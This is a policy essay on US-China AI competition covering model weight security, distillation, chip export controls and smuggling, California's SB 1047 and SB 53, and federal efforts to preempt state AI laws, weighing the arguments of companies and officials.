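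American labs have not reached that standard. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said the labs were not on track to have even the option of level-five security. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what that level requires, came out in May 2026.

Chip controls make stolen weights less useful, because a thief still needs chips to run the model at scale. RAND left models with published weights out of its study, since guarding weights has no value when anyone can download them.

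### Distillation

Distillation lets a company copy much of a model's ability without stealing anything from a server. Anthropic says Chinese labs have done this to American models on a large scale, opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around limits on who may use them. It calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage", but it also asked Congress to clarify that such attacks are illegal, so the law is evidently less clear than that phrase suggests.

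On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). They are right that it is common, and it isn't illegal in itself. The stronger American complaint is that the companies used fake accounts and broke OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service, which restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

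People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If copying explains most of China's progress, chip controls alone won't preserve the American lead, and American labs may do more to preserve it by blocking fraudulent accounts than the government does through export controls. Anthropic thinks the two measures work together, because distilling a model well takes a good deal of computing power.

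*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called Anthropic's paper, published during President Trump's visit to Beijing, "inexplicably ill-timed" because it urged Washington to slow China down when it could have called for dialogue. That week, Axios reported, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead. Anthropic agrees that China is more likely to negotiate with a country that has a large lead. The newspaper's complaint implies that China is less likely to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. Both effects seem plausible, and one protocol isn't enough to tell which is larger.

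### Why sell chips to China

Huang argued to Trump in person that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none of them (Phenomenal World, 2025). The argument assumes that Chinese developers will get chips from somewhere. If they buy from Nvidia, they build their models around American hardware, and Washington could later threaten to cut off their supply. If they can't, they turn to Huawei, whose sales to them pay for better chips. Huawei could then sell those chips in other countries and take customers from American companies there too.

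*The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearPolicy, argued that American chipmakers can spend their revenue from China on research, and that Biden's controls had pushed Chinese firms to build up their own supply chains. On this view, the controls weakened the American companies that the country's lead depends on and shielded their Chinese rivals from American competition.

Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's American competitor AMD, made a more moderate case for selling chips at an event in September 2025. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, she said the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but selling others was a chance to spread American technology around the world.

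Huang and his allies also expect AI to develop more gradually than Anthropic does. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, explains the dispute in terms of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic thinks this process could soon become so fast that whoever is ahead at that point stays ahead. A few months' lead would then be worth more than any amount of chip revenue. Huang thinks self-improvement is another normal step in AI development. If he is right, China has time to build its own chip industry, and keeping it dependent on American suppliers for ten years might matter more than an eight-month lead at one step.

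*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the ChinAI newsletter's critique of the May 2026 paper, objected that Anthropic's forecast for transformative AI had moved from Amodei's 2026 or 2027 to 2028. The dates are closer than they sound, because 2028 is the year by which Anthropic expects such AI to have already arrived. But the newsletter is right that the urgency of Anthropic's case depends on the forecast. Denying chips helps most when the decisive period is short and near, and it helps less the longer Chinese chipmakers have to catch up.

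The claim that bans fund Huawei holds only if Huawei is short of customers, because then Nvidia's sales in China take revenue from it. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, those sales only give China more computing power. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, argued in January 2025 that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home, citing the lack of any notable cluster of its AI chips outside China. The production figures also support this. Anthropic thinks America could even lose customers elsewhere by selling to China. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, American chips serve so much of China's home market that Huawei can export its own.

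The case for selling chips to China is stronger in the longer run, because export controls guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, which gives them more reason to build factories. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, through programs such as Made in China 2025, and would continue with or without them. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's push for self-sufficiency. Rhodium also observes that Beijing is trying to do without American chips, so it is at best reluctant to buy them.

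China's dependence on American chips would give Washington leverage only if Washington were willing to cut off the supply, which the sellers oppose. And to keep Chinese developers from choosing Huawei, Nvidia has to offer them chips clearly better than Huawei's, and those chips will help them build better models. The sellers could coherently argue that the extra market share is worth a somewhat smaller gap between the best American and Chinese models, but they rarely say how many months of the gap they would give up. Rhodium estimated that, unless Chinese chip production grows quickly, strict enforcement would leave America with a much larger advantage in computing power by 2030 than selling China access under supervision would.

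### From the H20 to the remote-access rule

The rules have tightened and loosened since the Biden administration first restricted chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia could still sell China the H800 until officials banned it a year later. Nvidia then sold the H20, which the Trump administration blocked in the spring of 2025.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Companies and allied governments had protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had warned that Chinese firms were stockpiling chips before the rule's start date of May 15 and that any pause would let them buy more.

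By July, Huang had persuaded Trump to let the H20 back into China. The administration then planned to take 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from such sales. This charge doesn't fit either side's argument very well. It doesn't reduce the danger if the H20 helps China's military, and if selling the chip helps America win, the charge works against that by making the sales less profitable for American companies and giving Huawei a price advantage. Amodei, speaking at the same event as Su, said that selling these chips was "mortgaging our future as a country."

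By May 2026 the government had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the stronger H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip, according to the news article *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028*. At Davos that winter, Amodei had compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Supporters could defend the H20 as a weakened chip that kept China a step behind. That is harder to argue for the H200, so the case for selling it relies more on the value of keeping China dependent on American chips.

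Chinese companies also obtained smuggled chips. In its 2025 comment, Anthropic described smugglers hiding processors in fake baby bumps and packing them with live lobsters. Amodei had argued that January that a country could hide $1 billion of smuggling but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the price Anthropic gave for H100s, that would buy roughly 100,000 chips, which is a lot for one alleged scheme but far fewer than the millions Amodei thought China would need.

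The bigger gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could legally rent American chips in other countries and use them over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia, on chips they couldn't legally import. Amodei's limit on how many chips could be smuggled didn't apply to renting, because companies didn't have to hide it.

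The government restricted this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Data centers already providing that much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations there.

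The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau said the United States was committed both to the global adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from being used against the country. This statement combines the aims of those who would sell chips to China and those who would deny them, but gives no guidance for cases where the aims conflict.

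The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights. So Washington tightened chip controls while dropping a control on model weights, which advocates of denial also want to protect. The repeal probably changes little in practice, because BIS hadn't enforced the Diffusion Rule for 18 months. An export control also only limits where a company may send its own model and doesn't stop a spy from stealing it.

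By then, Nvidia was in serious trouble in Washington. Huang had resigned in November after leaks about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later. Rhodium recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. On November 23, the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist.

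Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

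Everyone at the hearing wanted to beat China. Huang told the senators that America must win the global AI race and blamed the smuggling on a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also said that losing the race was not an option. But he said the race was "not simply about market share", the measure Krishnan had proposed, and that if chips were reaching China the door "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, wants much more regulation of AI than most Republicans do. She said that whatever people thought about regulation, she hadn't met an American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

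Smuggling complicates the arguments of both sides. It shows that chips get past the controls, so sellers can argue that open trade would at least let them know who the buyers are. It also shows that Chinese buyers will take large risks to get Nvidia's chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's were good enough and easy to buy.

As of early December 2026, the US government was licensing some H200 sales to Chinese firms while making it harder for those firms to rent similar chips in Malaysia. The rules may change again soon. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until January 19, and the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Rhodium thinks Trump most likely won't commit fully to either policy.

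### Whose business each argument serves

Each camp accuses the other of presenting its business interests as patriotism. RealClearPolicy wrote that selling chips to China isn't bad for the United States but is "bad for Anthropic." Warren told the Senate hearing that Huang had spent years boosting his company's profits by putting national security at risk. According to Rhodium, Sacks presented Huang's resignation as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies.

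Nvidia and Anthropic both have a financial interest in this debate. Nvidia makes money on every chip it sells in China. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that charge less, and it would gain if they had fewer chips and couldn't train on its models' answers. It also needs a lot of computing power, so it benefits when fewer buyers bid for the same supply.

Anthropic's and Nvidia's commercial interests don't determine whether Huawei is short of customers or short of chips. They are a reason to check each company's evidence, especially where it has chosen one estimate out of several or relies on information outsiders can't see. Anthropic's figure for Huawei's output and Nvidia's assurances about where its chips end up both deserve that checking.

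Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Su would presumably make more money if AMD could sell its best chips in China, yet she said the government should control them. Huang's admission about smuggling invited tighter rules on his own products. Executives at leading Chinese labs have said that a shortage of chips is holding them back, which gives Washington a reason to keep the controls. Anthropic relies on those executives' statements, and it dismisses the Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile as "likely angling to influence US policymakers". They may well be, but RealClearPolicy makes the same objection to Anthropic, and the objection doesn't show that either side is wrong.

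## China in the fight over California's frontier-model bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. Its opponents said it would help China, an argument that depended on how much the bill would slow American companies.

### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations) and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of these at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

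Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to do three main things:

- Protect the model against theft and misuse, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign spy agencies.
- Be able to shut down the model and every copy under its own control.
- Write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers, and publish it with sensitive parts removed.

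Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably bad. The developer could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have needed a yearly outside audit and had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of model weights.

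The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million, plus any damages.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed the bill, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024). Eight Democrats in California's congressional delegation also opposed it, Roll Call (2024) reported, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker. Supporters included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and about 120 current and former employees of leading AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).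 The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9.

### How opponents brought in China

Andreessen Horowitz made the boldest claim, that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development." It made this claim on a website it launched, stopsb1047.com, which also gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. In a letter to Wiener that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" to add burdens. As evidence, it cited a New York Times article about the narrowing gap. The article was relevant to the size of the lead, but not to how SB 1047 would affect it.

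OpenAI mentioned China less often. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, did so once in his August 21 letter to Wiener opposing the bill, writing that a federal framework would help the United States "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China" (OpenAI, 2024).

*How a California bill could have national implications in US' tech race*, a Sacramento Bee op-ed from the investor Khosla Ventures, said that more advanced AI in China's hands was a much larger danger than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". But SB 1047 did not depend on AI becoming sentient. Most of the harms it listed involved people using an AI model to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

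The trade groups SIIA and CTA warned in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security and send users to "less safe foreign models", but they didn't say which countries' models they meant. In a letter to the Assembly speaker, Representatives Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) mostly argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to write into law. Near the end, they added that America led China in AI but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed".

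None of these four letters estimated how much the bill would shrink the US lead over China. They made narrower claims that developers would leave California, that the bill would harm open models, and that only the federal government should handle national security.

### Whether developers would leave

Kwon predicted that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and Andreessen Horowitz named China among the places they might go. It is hard to believe they would choose China, since it was already regulating its own AI companies. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that SB 1047 was less restrictive than similar rules in China and Europe. Developers were far more likely to move to Texas, which would hurt California but barely change America's lead over China.

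Wiener replied that leaving California wouldn't let companies avoid the bill, because it covered any company doing business in the state. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office, he called the threat to leave a "tired argument" and said technology companies had made the same threat over the state's data privacy law but stayed. Andreessen Horowitz disputed his reading, saying that nothing in the bill limited its duties to developers who did business in California and that states generally can't regulate conduct outside their borders. The firm had a point about the wording, since even the final version defined a developer by the model it trained and did not mention where it did business. But the bill also restricted the release of models, and California has a much stronger claim to regulate products offered to Californians than conduct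 outside the state.

Neither reading gives much support to the claim about China. If Andreessen Horowitz was right, companies could have escaped the law by moving to another state, and the United States would have lost little of its lead. If Wiener was right, companies had no reason to move, and the effect on the lead depended on how much the law would slow them wherever they were.

Apple and Meta had recently said they would withhold some AI products from the European Union, which gave Andreessen Horowitz some evidence that companies respond to regulation. But keeping a product out of one market is a much smaller step than moving a company, and Apple blamed an EU law on large technology platforms, not a safety rule. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, called the fear of an exodus "contrived". In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they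 said that OpenAI had made the same threat about the EU's AI Act and had not carried it out.

They also argued that SB 1047 mostly required what developers had already promised to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. If so, a company that was keeping those promises would have had fairly little extra work to do.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account of what that work would involve, and its position changed over the summer. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written. Its main objections were that the state could sue companies before any harm had occurred, and that a new agency would write standards for a field without settled practices. Legislators then dropped the agency and narrowed the state's power to sue before harm, but did not make all the changes Anthropic wanted. On August 21, the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic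 (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It now thought the cost of complying was probably manageable for a company like itself.

Anthropic competed with Chinese companies and would have had to follow the law, so its judgment of SB 1047 is good evidence against the claim that the bill would give those companies the lead. It is weaker evidence about other companies' costs, because Anthropic already had a safety policy much like the one the bill required. Neither of Anthropic's letters mentioned China. Less than two months after the second letter, Amodei publicly proposed that democracies deny their adversaries chips.

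### Whether open models would suffer

Lofgren and Eshoo feared that the bill would push developers to keep their most capable models closed, even though open research had produced many of the field's key innovations. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected to the shutdown requirement in particular. According to Kohler, she thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to shut down.

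The final text limited the shutdown duty to models that a developer controlled, which largely addressed Li's objection. Meta would not have had to switch off a copy of its Llama model that someone else had downloaded.

The bill would still have made publishing weights riskier. A developer would have had to consider what people might do to a model after its release, including removing its safeguards, and could not have released it if a modified copy posed an unreasonable risk. A company that keeps its weights secret can block dangerous requests and cut off users who make them. Meta gave up that control by publishing its weights, so it would probably have found the bill harder to comply with than OpenAI would have.

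The critics were therefore probably right that SB 1047 would have discouraged some companies from publishing their largest models. That could have reduced America's lead in adoption but helped preserve the gap between the two countries' best models, since Chinese labs also use American open models. Andreessen Horowitz cited both China and open models in arguing against the bill, without considering that the two arguments might conflict. Kwon did acknowledge that choosing between open and closed models involves trade-offs with export controls, and gave this as a reason to leave the matter to Washington.

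### Whether only Washington should handle national security

Kwon argued that federal agencies have the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for a small number of specialists. Lofgren and Eshoo said they had often defended California's laws, including its privacy laws, from being overridden by Congress, but that the state should defer on AI safety. They also expected the federal government to negotiate international rules.

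These are serious arguments about who should regulate AI, but they have little bearing on whether the United States stays ahead of China. A federal law with the same duties would slow American developers about as much as a state law would. Kwon's argument is stronger against conflicting laws in many states, a predicted consequence of SB 1047.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act but doubted that it would. Anthropic gave the same reason for accepting a state law. Writing for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, Gandhi said in *Setting the Record Straight* that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state that was trying to act. Congress could also have overridden the bill, which would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

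Kwon had pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI as a sign of federal progress, but President Trump revoked it five months later. Although Kwon couldn't have known this, the revocation supports Wiener's view that California shouldn't have relied on Washington.

Wiener's best-known reply was that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was nearly true. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board, but not to the safety protocols, the testing or the shutdown requirement. Wiener went too far when he took this to mean that OpenAI considered those duties reasonable. Still, a company that says a law will slow its research should be able to name the provision that would slow it.

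### The supporters' national security case

Supporters said much about national security but little about China. Wiener argued that testing models for catastrophic dangers could only make the country safer. He publicized endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs. Shanahan said the bill dealt with "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks to civil society and national security". Bengio and colleagues mentioned China only to compare its rules with California's.

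Supporters of SB 1047 could have made a stronger argument from the US lead over China. In the months before the vote, RAND and Leopold Aschenbrenner had both warned that foreign governments might steal American model weights. The bill would have legally required developers to protect their weights and report thefts. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had suffered a "major security breach", but they cited it as evidence that the company was untrustworthy and did not connect it to China.

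The bill would also have made large data centers identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and assess whether those customers meant to train one. That could have helped reveal Chinese companies using American computers. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove this requirement, saying it duplicated federal rules, but it stayed in the bill.

These provisions might have protected part of the lead while the safety duties slightly reduced it. How much they would have protected is uncertain because the bill required only "reasonable" security, which could have fallen well short of what RAND thought necessary to stop the most capable governments.

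### Newsom's veto

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention China or any other foreign competitor. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about holding back innovation. But his main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules to consider whether someone was using a system in a high-risk setting.

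If legislators had followed that reasoning, they might have written a law covering more companies than SB 1047 did, which Andreessen Horowitz did not want. Newsom also disagreed with people who said California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. Lofgren praised the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level.

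Newsom's veto message may not have listed everything that influenced him. In *Lies and deception*, a sharp critique of Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, Lovely writes that members of Newsom's own party had urged him to veto the bill and that the firm had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. The argument about China may have mattered to some of the people who pressed him, but Newsom did not adopt it.

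### SB 53 and OpenAI's second letter

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI experts to advise the state. In July 2025 Wiener amended a new bill, SB 53, to include their recommendations, according to Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors. SB 53 required the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most serious safety incidents, and it protected employees who raised concerns (Scott Wiener's office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*). The duty to publish safety reports applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (All Global News, *Scott Wiener on AI Dangers & Big Tech Transparency*). SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, yearly outside audit, and ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

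OpenAI used the argument about China much more heavily this time. Christopher Lehane, who had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws like SB 1047, wrote to Newsom on August 11. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued again that Chinese companies "are unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent rules burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) counted about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year.

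Lehane wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He did not name SB 53 or ask Newsom to veto it. His request was much smaller than Kwon's, and it was reasonable if the other rules were equally strict, because it would have spared companies from doing the same work twice.

Lehane also wrote that the EU code, which OpenAI was about to sign, already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. By his own account, then, OpenAI had already agreed to do much of what California might require. If OpenAI could accept European rules that Chinese companies might ignore, it is hard to see why similar rules from California would put it at a serious disadvantage.

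Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He probably signed it because it required less than SB 1047 and followed the advice of his own experts. It told companies to disclose how they handled risks but didn't let the state decide which risks were unreasonable, a power that had been one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. Its revenue threshold also made it harder to claim that the law would crush start-ups. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 regulated only the biggest models, but that objection evidently wasn't decisive, because SB 53 also focused on the biggest companies.

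Fear of China does not explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025. Between the two decisions, DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI's warning about China became more forceful, so if that argument had stopped SB 1047, it should have been at least as effective against SB 53. The bills differed enough that this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Newsom's veto message, which did not mention China.

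Lehane's warning about many states writing their own rules has partly come true. By September 2026 New York and Illinois also had frontier safety laws, although three laws are far fewer than the 1,000 bills OpenAI had counted. That month Scott Wiener's office announced, in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, that the legislators behind all three laws were calling on leading AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, under an agreement that outsiders could verify. Unless Chinese developers slowed down too, such a pact would probably reduce America's lead more than SB 53's reporting rules would. Opponents could then make a stronger argument about competition with China than they had against either California bill.

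## Overriding state laws and resisting federal testing

While OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz were fighting bills in California, they and their allies were also asking the federal government to override state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of state rules would let China catch up. Some of the same people later used the argument about China to oppose the federal government's own plans, and in May 2026 President Trump called off an order on testing AI models about three hours before the signing ceremony.

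### The case for one national rule

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a House subcommittee one of the fullest arguments for preemption in September 2025. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York. He feared that states would define terms like "high risk" AI in dozens of different ways, forcing companies to check their products against every definition. Like Andreessen Horowitz, he thought this would be hardest on small companies.

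Thierer also thought that one or two big states could set the rules for everyone, because a company that sells the same product nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state's rules. AI services tend to improve as more people use them, so barriers between states could make American products worse as well as more expensive.

Competition with China makes the burden of state laws matter more. Compliance takes money that could be spent on better models, and a developer that has to satisfy several states before each release will probably release later. Chinese developers are unlikely to obey state laws at all, as OpenAI's Christopher Lehane had told both the White House and Governor Newsom. Thierer said that allowing a patchwork of state laws would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" just as the race was getting underway.

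He wanted Congress to bar states from regulating frontier models and instead put CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, in charge of the models' safety. CAISI would get more money and authority if it needed them. States could still use their general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against people who did harm with AI. He pointed out that state officials lack the classified intelligence that federal officials can use to judge threats to national security.

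Some Democratic governors shared his worry about a patchwork of state rules. Jared Polis of Colorado had endorsed a moratorium on state AI laws, although his own state had passed one of the best known. Governors rarely ask Washington to limit their states' powers, so his view deserves some weight.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has been the Senate's main champion of preemption. At a hearing in May 2025, he said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by imposing European-style rules on its own developers. He and Thierer both credit the light federal policy of the 1990s for America's dominance of the internet. That history gives their argument some support, but Europe also lagged for reasons that had little to do with regulation, such as its smaller venture capital market.

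The argument about cost is most convincing for laws on how businesses use AI. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination applied both to companies that built AI and to those that used it in important decisions. Legislators delayed the law because of its costs and confusing provisions, and have since replaced it with a milder one.

The argument against a patchwork of state laws is less convincing for frontier models, which matter most if the lead means the gap between the two countries' best models. Only three states have laws on frontier safety, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI who works mostly on catastrophic risks, explains in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the transparency rules in New York and Illinois are substantially identical to those in California's SB 53. SB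 53 also exempts smaller developers from its duty to publish safety reports. So the small companies that a patchwork would hurt most are mostly not the ones whose models compete with DeepSeek's.

Thierer's two complaints are also hard to reconcile. If every company follows California's rules, then companies face one standard rather than fifty, and their real objection is to how strict it is. An equally strict federal law wouldn't resolve that objection. His best answer is that state laws may diverge further. Illinois already requires outside audits, which California's SB 53 does not.

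### The political funds

AI companies and investors have spent heavily to elect people who favor a national rule. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety bill. The network's leaders said that laws like his would slow American progress and could let China win the AI race.

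That was a big claim to make about one state's safety bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the bill that December. Its transparency rules closely match California's, so it can't have added much to what the big developers already had to do.

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded since the company was called Facebook, had been making this kind of argument for longer. It cited competition with China to oppose antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies, and later to oppose heavy regulation of AI. In 2025, Meta also started its own political funds to support industry-friendly state candidates.

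Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Candidates in both parties can therefore get funding from the AI industry whichever position they take, although Leading the Future started with far more money.

### From the moratorium to the December 2025 order

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have blocked nearly all state laws written specifically for AI and, Bullock writes, replaced them with "essentially nothing". It would have spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud.

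The Senate was passing the bill under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes measures unrelated to spending or taxes. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children's safety and musicians' rights, to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on those subjects. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

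That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and some senators objected mainly because Congress was offering no federal standards to replace the state laws. Still, nearly everyone who spoke for the moratorium had cited China, and the argument failed to keep the support of even Republican senators.

Its supporters tried again that autumn. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating preemption language they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. Trump backed them, posting that China would easily catch up unless America had a single federal standard. The defense bill suited a national security argument, but its main attraction was presumably that Congress passes one every year. Congressional leaders left preemption out of the bill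 in early December.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. Like the bills, it presented state regulation as an obstacle to winning a race with America's adversaries. A president can't override state laws by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave child-safety laws alone.

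The order doesn't seem to have deterred many states. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), states were increasingly regulating AI six months later. Semafor reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for state AI rules with the White House's permission. Fourteen months earlier, the company had listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages. It may have concluded that favorable state laws were the best it could get while Congress was deadlocked, but its new strategy is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim.

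### Opponents who also want to beat China

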